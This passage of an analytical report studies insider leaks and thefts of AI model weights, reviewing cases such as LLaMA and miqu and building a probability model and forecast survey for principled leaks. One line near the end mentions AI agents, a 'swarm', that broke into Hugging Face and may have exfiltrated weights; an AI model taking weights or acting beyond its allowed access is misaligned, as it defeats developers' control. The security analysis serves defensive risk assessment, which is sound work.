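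Fairness explains what Khan did in the 1970s better than it explains his later exports. His complaint about Israel might explain the exports to Libya and Iran, but hardly those to North Korea. It is also unclear how far he acted alone. President Pervez Musharraf, who pardoned him the day after his confession, called the smuggling "a one-man act", but Time reported that Khan blamed the army for benefiting from his work and then betraying him. If his government approved the exports, he was carrying out its policy rather than defying it.

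Khan also chose who got the technology. He wanted Pakistan to match India and would have had no reason to publish centrifuge designs that any rival could use. An insider at an AI company who feels his country has been treated unfairly might likewise give the weights only to its government, which would be spying rather than a principled leak. The way Khan got access is the part of his case most relevant to AI companies. He had an ordinary technical job at a contractor, and companies that consider only their own senior researchers as potential leakers would overlook someone like him.

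## Leaks and thefts at AI companies since 2022

The withheld weights of at least three models have leaked since 2022, and as far as anyone knows, no employee of the developers leaked them. The leaks followed Meta sending LLaMA to outside researchers, Mistral giving a prototype to a customer, and a hacker breaking into the startup NovelAI. In the same period, prosecutors and companies accused several AI lab employees of taking secrets, but those cases involved documents and recordings, and nobody published a model.

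| Case | Who acted | What got out | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, October 2022 | Unidentified hacker | Weights and source code, published | Unknown |
| Linwei Ding at Google, 2022–2023 | Employee | Over 2,000 pages on chips and data center software | His own business in China |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Unidentified, probably someone with a researcher's copy | Weights, published | Unknown |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Outside hacker | Details of GPT-4 | Unknown |
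| "miqu", January 2024 | A customer's employee, according to Mistral | Weights, published | Enthusiasm, according to Mistral |
| Xuechen Li at xAI, 2025 | Employee (alleged) | Confidential files (alleged) | A job at a competitor (alleged) |
| Claude Mythos drafts, March 2026 | Nobody on purpose | Unpublished documents | Accident |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI, 2026 | Employee (alleged) | Recordings of meetings (alleged) | Business or a foreign government, prosecutors suggested |

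### Meta's LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 as a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta claimed that the second smallest beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most tests despite being less than a tenth of its size. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and company laboratories could apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. The license prohibited commercial use.

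This arrangement did some of what openness advocates want. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a US intelligence research program that looked for hidden backdoors in AI models. They credit LLaMA's release with allowing the program to start work on large language models.

On 3 March, a week after the announcement, an anonymous user posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan, where hobbyists were discussing chatbots. Someone then proposed adding the link to Meta's GitHub page, supposedly to save Meta bandwidth. The four models together took up about 235 gigabytes, so a fast home connection could download them overnight. Mistral Large 4 is roughly nine times that size.

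Nobody has publicly identified the poster, who is not known to have explained the leak. They may have believed that science should be open. They may also have wanted to please other hobbyists, or to run a chatbot without a company's filters. The GitHub proposal reads like a joke, and it may have come from somebody else.

The person who posted LLaMA's weights may not have been an insider. Meta emailed a download link to successful applicants, so the poster could have been an approved researcher, a friend who was forwarded the link, or a stranger who lied on the form. No public evidence rules out a Meta employee either. An approved researcher is the simplest explanation, but LLaMA isn't a confirmed case of leaking on principle, because the poster's identity and motive are unknown.

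Meta told reporters that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but that it still thought its approach balanced responsibility and openness. It kept sharing the model with researchers and sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies, including GitHub and Hugging Face. The requests did little to slow hobbyists, one of whom had the smallest model running on a laptop within about a week of the leak. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to criticize how the company had released the model. In July Meta published its successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download and for most commercial uses.

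The LLaMA leak could encourage someone tempted to leak a model today, because the leaker apparently escaped punishment, hobbyists built useful software around the files, and Meta soon adopted the policy an openness advocate would have wanted. But Meta already favored sharing its research and may well have published Llama 2 without the leak. LLaMA was also far less capable than a model that can break into operating systems, and a developer that had withheld such a model because it was dangerous would have much more reason to pursue whoever leaked it.

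### Mistral's "miqu"

In late January 2024 a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model to Hugging Face as miqu-1-70b without saying who had made it, and a link appeared on 4chan. People who tried the model noticed that its answers were much like those of Mistral's models and that it used the same prompt format. It also scored surprisingly well on some tests, and many guessed that it was Mistral Medium, which the company sold only as a service.

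Within days, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old model. He said Mistral had trained it from Llama 2 so that the company could start working quickly with a few selected customers. The leaked copy was watermarked and quantized, meaning its weights had been rounded to take up less space.

Mensch's account is the only evidence of who leaked the model, and he had some interest in making the leak sound harmless. But he could probably check who was responsible. If Mistral had put a different watermark (a hidden mark in the files) in each customer's copy, it could have identified the customer whose copy leaked. That customer would then have had to find the individual employee.

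On Mensch's account, miqu is the nearest known case to a principled weight leak. Mistral had withheld the model, and an insider, employed by a customer with access to it, released the weights to the public. The employee's motive is unknown, and they have given no public explanation. Mensch's word "over-enthusiastic" could describe someone who believed that good models belong to everyone, or someone who was excited about a new model and wanted to show it off. The evidence fits the second description slightly better, because the employee posted under an invented name and made no argument for openness, and a person making a point about secrecy would normally say what the point was.

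Mistral's reaction was even milder than Meta's. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page, suggesting that the uploader consider crediting Mistral. The company had little reason to worry, because the model was out of date and Mistral had built its reputation on publishing weights. Four weeks later it announced a stronger model, Mistral Large, and did not release the weights.

The largest of the miqu files was under 50 gigabytes. Even on a connection limited to 10 megabits per second, it would have taken about 11 hours to copy, compared with 19 days for Mistral Large 4. Mistral's customer already had the file, so Mistral could not have limited or monitored the transfer.

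### Employees who took secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. They could have helped a competitor build a data center for training models, but did not contain a model. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. He told investors he could copy and modify Google's system.

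The original indictment alleged that Ding pasted text from Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them. Google discovered the uploads only after he had given notice. His success is better evidence that documents are hard to protect than that weights are, because this method would not work for terabytes of numbers.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August a federal judge threw out part of the verdict, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reported that the judge ruled the evidence could not prove that Ding knew or intended, while he was uploading, that the Chinese government would benefit. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent program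 later, in 2023. The ruling is one judge's view of one set of facts, but it suggests that prosecutors would also struggle to win an espionage case against someone who published weights for everyone and had dealt with no government.

The seven trade secret convictions stood. Each carries up to ten years, but on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months, NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports. The sentence was still above the standard range of zero to six months, which the judge thought did not fully reflect the theft's seriousness. The range was presumably that low because the court attributed little or no financial loss to the theft. Someone who leaks weights should still expect a longer sentence, because a developer whose best model became free could point to lost sales. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has put sanctions on his business network,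 according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Part of Ding's application to the talent program resembles the fairness argument. According to the Department of Justice, he wrote that he planned to help China reach computing capabilities "on par with the international level". But he was asking officials for support, had a company that stood to profit, and hid both Chinese ventures from Google. He would very likely have taken the files even if he had no belief about fairness between nations.

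Money is also the alleged motive in the case of Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on the Grok models at Elon Musk's xAI. In a civil lawsuit filed in August 2025, xAI accused him of copying confidential files shortly after he accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of his xAI shares. It also claimed that he had tried to hide the copying and had admitted taking files. These are one side's allegations, and xAI did not accuse him of publishing anything. If the sequence is right, it fits the suspicion that employees have less reason to protect a company once they have sold their shares.

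Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on 9 October 2026 over a hidden recording device. According to the criminal complaint, OpenAI staff found the recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026) adds that he had no permission to attend meetings there. Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

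In October prosecutors argued that the Saudi engineer might have wanted to improve his business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. They quoted a message in which a member of the Saudi royal family told him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the US did, and his reply, "100", which usually signals agreement. A few days earlier, his lawyer had stressed that he was charged with breaking a recording law, not with stealing trade secrets or working as a foreign agent, according to The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026).

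The espionage theory had weakened by late November. Prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government, and the judge granted him bail. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. But at the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had recovered 540 recordings, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade secret material on his computer, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. An engineer might have such material for ordinary reasons, and nobody has tested the claim at trial. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and is out on a $1 million bond. His lawyer looks forward to defending the case, according to *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released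 on bond* (Combs, 2026). The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defense plans to ask for a delay.

A separate indictment, also still unproven, accuses three engineers of stealing trade secrets from Google and other technology companies and moving confidential data to places including Iran, according to the Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*.

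Some employees have lost their jobs for sharing information they considered important for safety. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only asked three outside researchers to comment on a document about safety and security, after removing anything sensitive. Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info*, and others reported that the company dismissed three more researchers in October 2026, at least two of them over contact with outside safety groups. The employee cases therefore include people who say they acted on principle, namely that outsiders should be able to examine how a company handles danger. Nobody has accused them of trying to release a model.

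### Break-ins and an accident

NovelAI sold a service for generating stories and anime-style pictures. In October 2022, days after the company launched its image generator, a hacker got into its code repositories. The stolen material, including the image model's weights, soon appeared on BitTorrent. People ran the model on their own graphics cards, and it influenced many later amateur image models.

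The NovelAI hacker's motive is unknown. The company had built its image model on Stable Diffusion, whose weights were published in August 2022, and some people felt that NovelAI's improvements should be free too. Even if the hacker agreed, this would not be a leak by an insider. The case shows that one intruder can take a small company's whole product if the company stores its model weights with its code.

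In 2023 an outsider hacked OpenAI and took details about GPT-4, and OpenAI said the person had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, according to The Indian Express. In October 2026 a security startup, Cathedral Systems, claimed to have entered Anthropic's systems and gained access to Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic described the exposed data as business contacts and basic account records, which doesn't match Cathedral's account well. Neither company mentioned weights, and Cathedral's chief executive did not respond to a request for comment.

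In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents because its content management system made uploaded files public by default, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). The documents included drafts of a blog post announcing Claude Mythos. Two versions differed mainly in the model's name, and both described the model as far ahead of others in cyber capability.

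Nobody could run Mythos using the drafts, and no employee had decided to release them. They are relevant to a principled leak mainly because they revealed that the company was holding back a powerful model. An employee can't complain publicly about a secret model without breaking a confidence, and an exposure like this one removes that obstacle.

### No known employee leak on principle

As of December 2026, no public report identifies an employee of a leading AI developer who released its model weights, either because he thought it wrong to withhold them or for any other reason. This is the most useful fact in the record, because a working copy of a leading model would attract attention within hours.

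It could still be wrong. The LLaMA poster remains anonymous, and the origin of a leaked model is not always clear. For a few days users could only guess where miqu had come from, and the public found out because Mensch chose to confirm it. If a developer said nothing about a leak of an old or unreleased model, the public might never learn its origin, especially if the model was no better than the open ones already available.

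Three kinds of incident would also leave no trace in public:

- An employee may have copied weights and never published them. He might be waiting for a reason, such as a government order he finds intolerable, or he might have lost his nerve.
- A company may have stopped an attempt and quietly dismissed the employee.
- A company may have settled with a former employee who returned the files and promised silence. Civil suits like xAI's become public because the company chooses to file them.

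Privately held copies of model weights matter most for future leaks, because their holders have already completed the hardest technical step. They also make the record of past leaks hard to interpret. Someone who copied a model in 2024 and kept it would have little reason to publish it now that open-weight models are better, so some people may have copied weights to leak them and then never done so, without anyone noticing.

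### Why the leaked weights came through outsiders

The outside researchers who had Meta's model and the customer who had Mistral's could copy the files without getting past the developer's security. In most of the employee cases, the person wanted to profit from what they took. Three leaks are too few to show that outsiders are more likely than employees to leak weights. If the two groups were equally likely to be the source of any leak, there would still be a one in eight chance that all three came from outside.

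The number of people who hold the files could explain much of the pattern. By July 2023 Meta had received more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA. If it had approved only one in a hundred, 1,000 outsiders would have had the weights, more than a careful developer would give access to a withheld model. Someone in a group that large could leak the weights within days, even if each member were as trustworthy as an employee.

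Outsiders also have less to lose. A customer's engineer has no shares in the developer, does not work beside the people who trained the model, and may never have met anyone who would be harmed. The developer's monitoring usually doesn't cover the customer's computers. Someone who would hesitate for months before betraying colleagues might upload a supplier's file on impulse, which is roughly how Mensch described the miqu leak.

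Both developers were also unusually friendly to openness. A recipient of LLaMA or miqu could justify leaking it as only speeding up releases by a company that published models anyway, but might take a warning about bioweapons more seriously. Neither leak is therefore much evidence of how people would treat a model that its developer considers dangerous.

The employee cases are also a biased sample. Prosecutors look for money and foreign ties because trade secret and espionage law depends on who was meant to benefit, and companies sue people who join competitors because a competitor can hurt them. An employee who quietly kept a copy out of conviction, with no new employer and no foreign contacts, would be much less likely to be prosecuted or sued.

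### Partner access in 2026

Developers now give their most restricted models to chosen partners first, or only to them. The Decoder reported that the exposed drafts described such a release for Mythos, with a small group of early-access customers testing it for cybersecurity before access gradually widened through Anthropic's API. This differs from the arrangement that failed at Mistral, where the customer had the weights on its own machines. An employee of an API customer could misuse the model or share a password, and the developer could then cut off the account, but the employee could not publish the weights because the customer does not have them.

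Wider API access therefore does not reopen the route by which LLaMA and miqu leaked, but giving the weight files to more organizations would. Cloud companies need the files to host a model, and armed forces or banks may insist on running a model on their own computers to keep their data on site. Outside evaluators may also ask to examine or retrain the weights directly. Suppose a developer has cut the number of its own staff who can copy a model to 20, then installs the model at ten partners, each with 30 engineers who can copy it. Now 320 people can copy the model, and the developer has vetted only 20 of them.

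The partners with access to restricted models in 2026 may be less likely to leak them than Mistral's early customer was. A bank that uses such a model to find holes in its own software would be among the first victims if attackers got it, so the bank's engineers have a selfish reason to keep it private. Staff at a university laboratory or a foreign government agency might feel less need to do so, particularly if they got access only after a long argument about who deserved it.

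A developer that must give partners its model weights can mark each copy, as Mistral apparently did, and tell every partner about the mark. The mark can't stop a copy from spreading, and a skilled person might be able to remove it, but it would leave a leaker less anonymous than the person who posted LLaMA. Hardware that runs a model without letting anyone read its weights would protect a partner's copy much better, because it would restrain even engineers the developer has never met.

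## Estimating the chance of a principled leak

There are no confirmed cases of insiders leaking model weights on principle, so nobody can estimate the chance of a leak from past cases. Analysts can still split the chance into parts, estimate each one roughly, and find out which estimates would change the answer most if they were wrong.

### The basic formula

Let the hazard, h, be the chance that one access holder (a person whose permissions are enough to copy the weights) leaks them in one year. The chance that this person does not leak is 1 − h. If a company has N access holders who decide independently and are all equally likely to leak, the chance that none of them does is (1 − h)^N. The chance of at least one leak in the year is therefore

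1 − (1 − h)^N.

When the risk is small, it is very close to N × h, so doubling either the number of people or the hazard roughly doubles it.

The hazard is itself a product of three shares:

h = b × w × c

Here b is the share of people with access who think withholding the model is wrong, w is the share of those people who become willing to leak in a given year, and c is the share of willing people who manage to copy and publish the weights. Willingness includes having given up on lawful outlets, because no one has separate figures for the two. Access is not a separate factor because N counts only people who already have it.

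Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 300 access holders, that 10% of them think it should publish its model, that 1 in 1,000 of those becomes willing to leak each year, and that half of those who become willing succeed. Then h, the yearly chance that a given access holder leaks the model, is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. The company's yearly chance of a leak is about 1.5%, or roughly one leak every 67 years. If 1 in 100 became willing instead, the yearly chance would be about 14%, or roughly one leak every seven years.

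The 2019 survey of researchers gives the 10% some support, since it suggests a rough range of 7% to 12% for closed companies, but the other figures are guesses.

### Why willingness is the weakest figure

Because the inputs are multiplied together, doubling any one of them has about the same effect. The input that could be furthest from its true value therefore matters most. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their example values. The low and high values are judgments about what is plausible, not measurements.

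| Input | Low value | High value | Yearly chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of access holders | 20 | 1,000 | 0.1% to 5% |
| Share who think withholding is wrong | 2% | 30% | 0.3% to 4% |
| Yearly share of those willing to leak | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.015% to 14% |
| Share of the willing who succeed | 1% | 90% | 0.03% to 3% |

A company knows how many people can copy its weights, even if outsiders don't. It can also estimate how often an attempt would succeed by asking a trusted employee to try. It could survey its staff about openness, though some would not answer honestly. But it has no good way to find out how many employees would commit a crime over the issue, because those who would are the least likely to say so and may not know it themselves until something provokes them.

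Historical cases support very different estimates. Taylor and Snow's estimate that fewer than 1 in 100,000 Americans with access to secrets ever commit treason supports the low end. Theodore Hall's case supports a figure near the high end. He was one of about 2,000 staff at Los Alamos. If a tenth of them shared his fear of an American monopoly (a guess), then 1 in 200 of that group acted on it over about two years, or 1 in 400 a year.

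This uncertainty raises the best overall estimate. Suppose willingness is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. The four resulting yearly chances of a leak average 3.9%, and almost 90% of that comes from the highest value. A value in the middle of the range, about 1 in 3,200, would give only 0.5%. Calculating from a sensible middle figure for willingness will therefore understate the risk.

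Published figures on disloyal staff can also mislead if they measure something other than principled leaks. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of very fast AI progress called AI 2027, starts by assuming that about 0.5% of the US employees with the most sensitive access are compromised. Dean calls this roughly consistent with the rate of spying among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project. If 0.5% were each person's yearly chance of leaking, a company with 300 access holders would have a 78% chance of a leak every year. But Dean's figure covers spies and coerced employees who pass secrets to a rival country, and they have every reason not to publish anything.

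### What a clean record can rule out

The absence of known leaks also limits how high the hazard can be. Suppose access holders have worked a total of Y person-years without a leak. If the hazard is h, the chance of that record is (1 − h)^Y. Statisticians often set the upper limit at the value of h that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − h)^Y = 0.05 gives a limit of about 3/Y, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

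Three companies with 300 access holders each would accumulate 3,000 person-years in a little over three years. If none of these people leaked, the upper limit on h would be 1 in 1,000. At that limit, the yearly chance of a leak at one such company would still be about 26%. The same record is just as consistent with an h of almost zero.

More access holders would make the record more informative. Dean assumed that in late 2024 around 1,000 employees at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could work with model weights in their daily research. If three companies had each had that many for four years, they would have accumulated 12,000 person-years, and the limit for 300 people would fall to about 7% a year. Lowering it to the 1.5% in the example would take 60,000 person-years without a leak, or 200 years at a company with 300 access holders.

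The probability that the true hazard lies below the upper limit is not necessarily 95%, because it depends on what one believed before looking at the record. Someone who began by treating every possible value of h as equally likely would, after 3,000 person-years without a leak, put the chance of a leak in the next year at about 9%. Someone who began with an average hazard of 1 in 20,000, with only as much confidence as a single known leak would justify, would lower their estimate of that chance from 1.5% to 1.3%. The two final estimates differ by a factor of seven because the record contains too little evidence to outweigh the starting assumptions.

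The record may also include a principled leak. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Nobody has established that LLaMA or miqu leaked on principle, but if one of them did, the upper limit would rise from 3/Y to about 4.7/Y, which after 3,000 person-years is 38% a year for 300 people. But the person-years would then also have to include the outside researchers and customers who held copies, which would lower the limit again.

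Some failures would leave no public trace. A January report by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes experts' concern that security at many AI labs is still closer to that of a university or startup, which leaves the labs vulnerable to insider threats and undetected compromise. A company that wouldn't notice someone copying its weights can't conclude that nobody tried during the year.

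Above all, how insiders behaved over the past few years may be a poor guide to the next few, because for most of that time they had less to object to. Until 2026, no government had barred foreign staff from using a model they had helped build, and few withheld models were both far ahead of the open ones and closed to most customers.

### Grimes's model of how long secrets last

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes made the best-known attempt to estimate how often people reveal a shared secret. He wanted to show that large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would not stay secret for long. His model assumes that each person who knows the secret has a small, constant chance p of revealing it each year, by accident or on purpose, and that one leak is enough to expose it. The resulting formula is almost the same as the one for weight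 leaks, with p in place of h.

Grimes estimated p from three real scandals. One was PRISM, the US National Security Agency surveillance program that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Another was the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades after penicillin became available. In the third, FBI laboratory staff gave misleading forensic evidence in court. For each case, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the scandal broke, then calculated the lowest p that fit this assumption. The last column applies his rates to 300 people.

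| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | p (per million people per year) | Yearly chance for 300 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 | 0.12% |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 | 0.13% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 | 7% |

Grimes used the lowest rate, about four in a million, for his main results to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. Even so, he calculated that 411,000 people, NASA's peak workforce, could not have hidden a faked moon landing for more than about four years. An AI company needs to know how high the risk might be, so relying on the lowest rate would be reckless. The 1.5% in the illustrative example lies between the results from his lowest and highest rates, but this is weak support because those results differ by a factor of 60.

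Critics quickly found a mathematical error. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment by nmrqip (2016) on the journal's website, pointed out that Grimes had used a formula for constant risk even where the number of conspirators changed. His graphs therefore showed the chance that a secret had already come out falling as conspirators died. The science writer Robbins (2017) objected in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, "You can't make a conspiracy secret again!" Grimes replaced the formula in *Correction* (March 2016). His estimates of p and his main results stood, because they assumed groups of constant size. He later used the corrected version in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

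The weakness of the data is a more serious problem. For the PRISM case, Grimes counted the NSA's entire workforce of 30,000, but Robbins pointed out that perhaps only hundreds or even tens of people knew about the program. If 300 people knew, p would be 100 times higher, and a group of 300 people with access would have about a 12% chance of a leak each year. Grimes overcounted deliberately, to keep p low.

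The philosopher Kurtis Hagen raises the opposite objection in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). He argues that Grimes looked only at secrets that came out. Nobody can list the secrets that people have kept, and leaving them out makes people seem more likely to talk than they are. Grimes conceded that this might inflate p but thought his other choices more than offset it. He may be right, but an estimate with large errors in opposite directions is not accurate just because they might cancel out.

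Hagen also complains that the three scandals have little in common. For example, the Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, so they were hardly keeping a secret in the usual sense. The editor who handled Grimes's paper replied under nmrqip's comment that three estimates were better than none. That is fair if people treat them as three rough examples and not as a general law.

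### Why exposing a scandal is not like copying a file

Unlike exposing a scandal, leaking model weights requires moving terabytes past a company's controls. Grimes's p also includes accidental disclosures, such as an employee letting a secret slip at dinner, whereas a principled leak of weights would be deliberate.

The moral position also differs, because the people who exposed all three of Grimes's scandals believed they had seen serious wrongdoing. Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors over several years before he exposed the FBI laboratory. An openness advocate usually objects to a lawful business decision and can take a job with a company that publishes its models. Advocates are therefore probably less willing to break the rules than people who have found out that men are dying untreated.

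In one respect, though, weights are easier to leak effectively. Hagen observes that confessions and rumors often fail to convince anyone, so some conspirators may have talked without being believed. Someone who doubts they would be believed may keep quiet, but a weight leaker doesn't have that worry, because people can test the model.

If Grimes's head counts are accurate, his rates probably overstate how often insiders would manage to leak weights on principle. Correcting the head counts could easily raise the estimate by more than these differences lower it. His study is most useful for its method, which requires anyone making an estimate to state how many people are involved and for how long.

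### A grievance that many people share

The basic formula assumes that access holders decide independently, but a single unpopular decision can anger dozens of them. Suppose that in nine years out of ten, 1 in 1,000 advocates becomes willing to leak, and that in the tenth year a decision by the company or a government raises the figure to 1 in 100. With the other inputs unchanged, the yearly chance of a leak averages 2.7%, and half of that comes from the bad year. A company that estimated its risk from the quiet years would get 1.5%, about a ninth of the true figure for the bad year.

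However, when leaks are bunched, the same average rate produces fewer years with a leak. In an extreme case, there is no risk in 99 years out of 100, and the expected number of leaks in the other year is three. The average is 0.03 leaks a year, which would mean a 3% yearly chance of a leak if the risk were spread evenly. Here the chance is just under 1%, because the leaks would all come in that one year. Once someone has published a model, it makes little difference if a colleague publishes it again.

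Colleagues also influence one another directly. An advocate who learns that others share her anger may feel more justified in leaking, or may join them in a public protest and feel no need to leak. Grimes acknowledges that his model ignores such interactions and suggests simulating conspirators as individuals with different traits. A simulation would still need figures for how strongly one person's decision affects another's, and nobody has those figures for weight leaks.

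### A few people with most of the hazard

Access holders are not all equally likely to leak, but when individual risks are small, a company's total risk depends almost entirely on how many access holders it has and their average risk. Suppose that 297 of a company's 300 access holders would never leak and that each of the other three has a 0.5% chance of leaking each year. The company's yearly chance of a leak is about 1.5%, roughly the same as if all 300 had a 0.005% chance.

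The difference becomes important when the company reduces access. If it let 20 of the 300 keep access, choosing them without knowing who the three were, there would be an 81% chance that none of the three was left, and the risk would be gone. In most of the remaining cases, one of the three would still have access and the risk would be 0.5% a year. The company could not tell which had happened, so it would still need controls that stop anyone from acting alone to copy the weights, even though the average risk had fallen to 0.1% a year.

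### Several companies with similar models

If several companies have models of similar ability, it may hardly matter to the public whose model leaks. If five companies each have a 1.5% yearly chance of a leak and their staff act independently, the chance that at least one model leaks is about 7% in a year and 53% in ten years. For one company, the ten-year chance is 14%. The ten-year figures assume that nothing changes in that time, which is very unlikely in this industry.

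One careless company can account for most of this risk. If four of the five have the hazard in the example and the fifth has ten times that hazard, the fifth contributes about 70% of the expected leaks. Halving the risk at all four careful companies would prevent fewer leaks than halving it at the careless one. A government that wants to prevent leaks should therefore worry more about minimum standards than about the best company's security.

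Leaks at different companies are not fully independent either. A government order could anger staff at all five in the same week. A successful leak at one might encourage imitators at the other four, but it could also prompt those companies to tighten their security within days.

### When access widens or narrows

If the number of access holders changes but the hazard per person stays the same, the chance of a leak depends only on the total person-years. Grimes's corrected formula in effect uses this total. A company that keeps 300 access holders for three years has 900 person-years and, at 1 in 20,000 per person-year, a 4.4% chance of a leak. If it cuts the number to 100 in the second year and 20 in the third, it has 420 person-years and a 2.1% chance. Turnover alone does not change the total, as the example of 300 jobs with 60 new hires a year showed.

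Dean expects leading companies to give only 100 to 300 people privileged access to their research secrets through 2027, and fewer than 100 after that, as AI automates more of the research. Access to weights might shrink in the same way, but giving partners copies of the weights could widen it again.

The hazard per person may rise as access shrinks. Grimes thought that removing conspirators quickly would create panic and disunity among the rest, making each of them more likely to talk. Researchers who are losing access to a model they built may likewise feel insulted, and some may copy it while they still can. A company would be wise to announce in advance why it is cutting access, but not exactly when.

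### Forecasts of leaked or stolen weights

Forecasters have not published a probability for a principled leak by an insider. Most of the questions they have answered combine leaks with theft or cover only theft.

The broadest forecasting question is *Will the model weights of any AI system ... be stolen or leaked before January 1, 2030?* on Metaculus, a site that pools people's predictions. It covers the theft or leak of weights from any frontier AI lab's system, whether by a Chinese spy, a criminal gang or a principled engineer. In late December 2024 it had only six forecasters, too few for their combined forecast to be very reliable.

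Traders on Manifold, who bet with play money, gave a 41% chance to *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights ... were compromised in a cyberattack before 2027?* on 9 May 2026. The question resolves yes only if Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses that it believes a cyberattack took the weights of a proprietary model. Two traders argued in the comments for 18% and about 25%, partly because a company that lost its weights might not admit it. Copying by an employee who had permission to open the files might not count as a cyberattack. Another Manifold market, *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* from a frontier developer before 2030, stood at 50% in December 2025 with three traders.

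AI agents might also take weights without any human insider deciding to leak them. On 9 September 2026, 14 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 7% chance to *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" ... exfiltrated any OpenAI model weights?*, a question about the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July.

In a forum post on why attackers might steal weights, Dave Banerjee thinks outside activists are very unlikely to steal a model in order to publish it. Banerjee suggests this would change mainly if attackers with little skill became able to break into AI labs. An employee who already has access doesn't need the skill to break in, so this argument gives little reassurance about insiders.

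The closest forecasting question to a principled leak concerns OPT-175B, a model that Meta shared with approved researchers. In Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), which was open from May 2022 until the end of the year, the median of 57 forecasters gave a 1% chance of a leak or hack. No leak occurred. Two months after the question closed, someone posted the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had shared with researchers in much the same way. The forecasters may still have been right about OPT-175B, since it was less useful to hobbyists than LLaMA and far harder to run at home. But the LLaMA leak suggests that 1% is too low as an estimate of the general risk of sharing weights with researchers.
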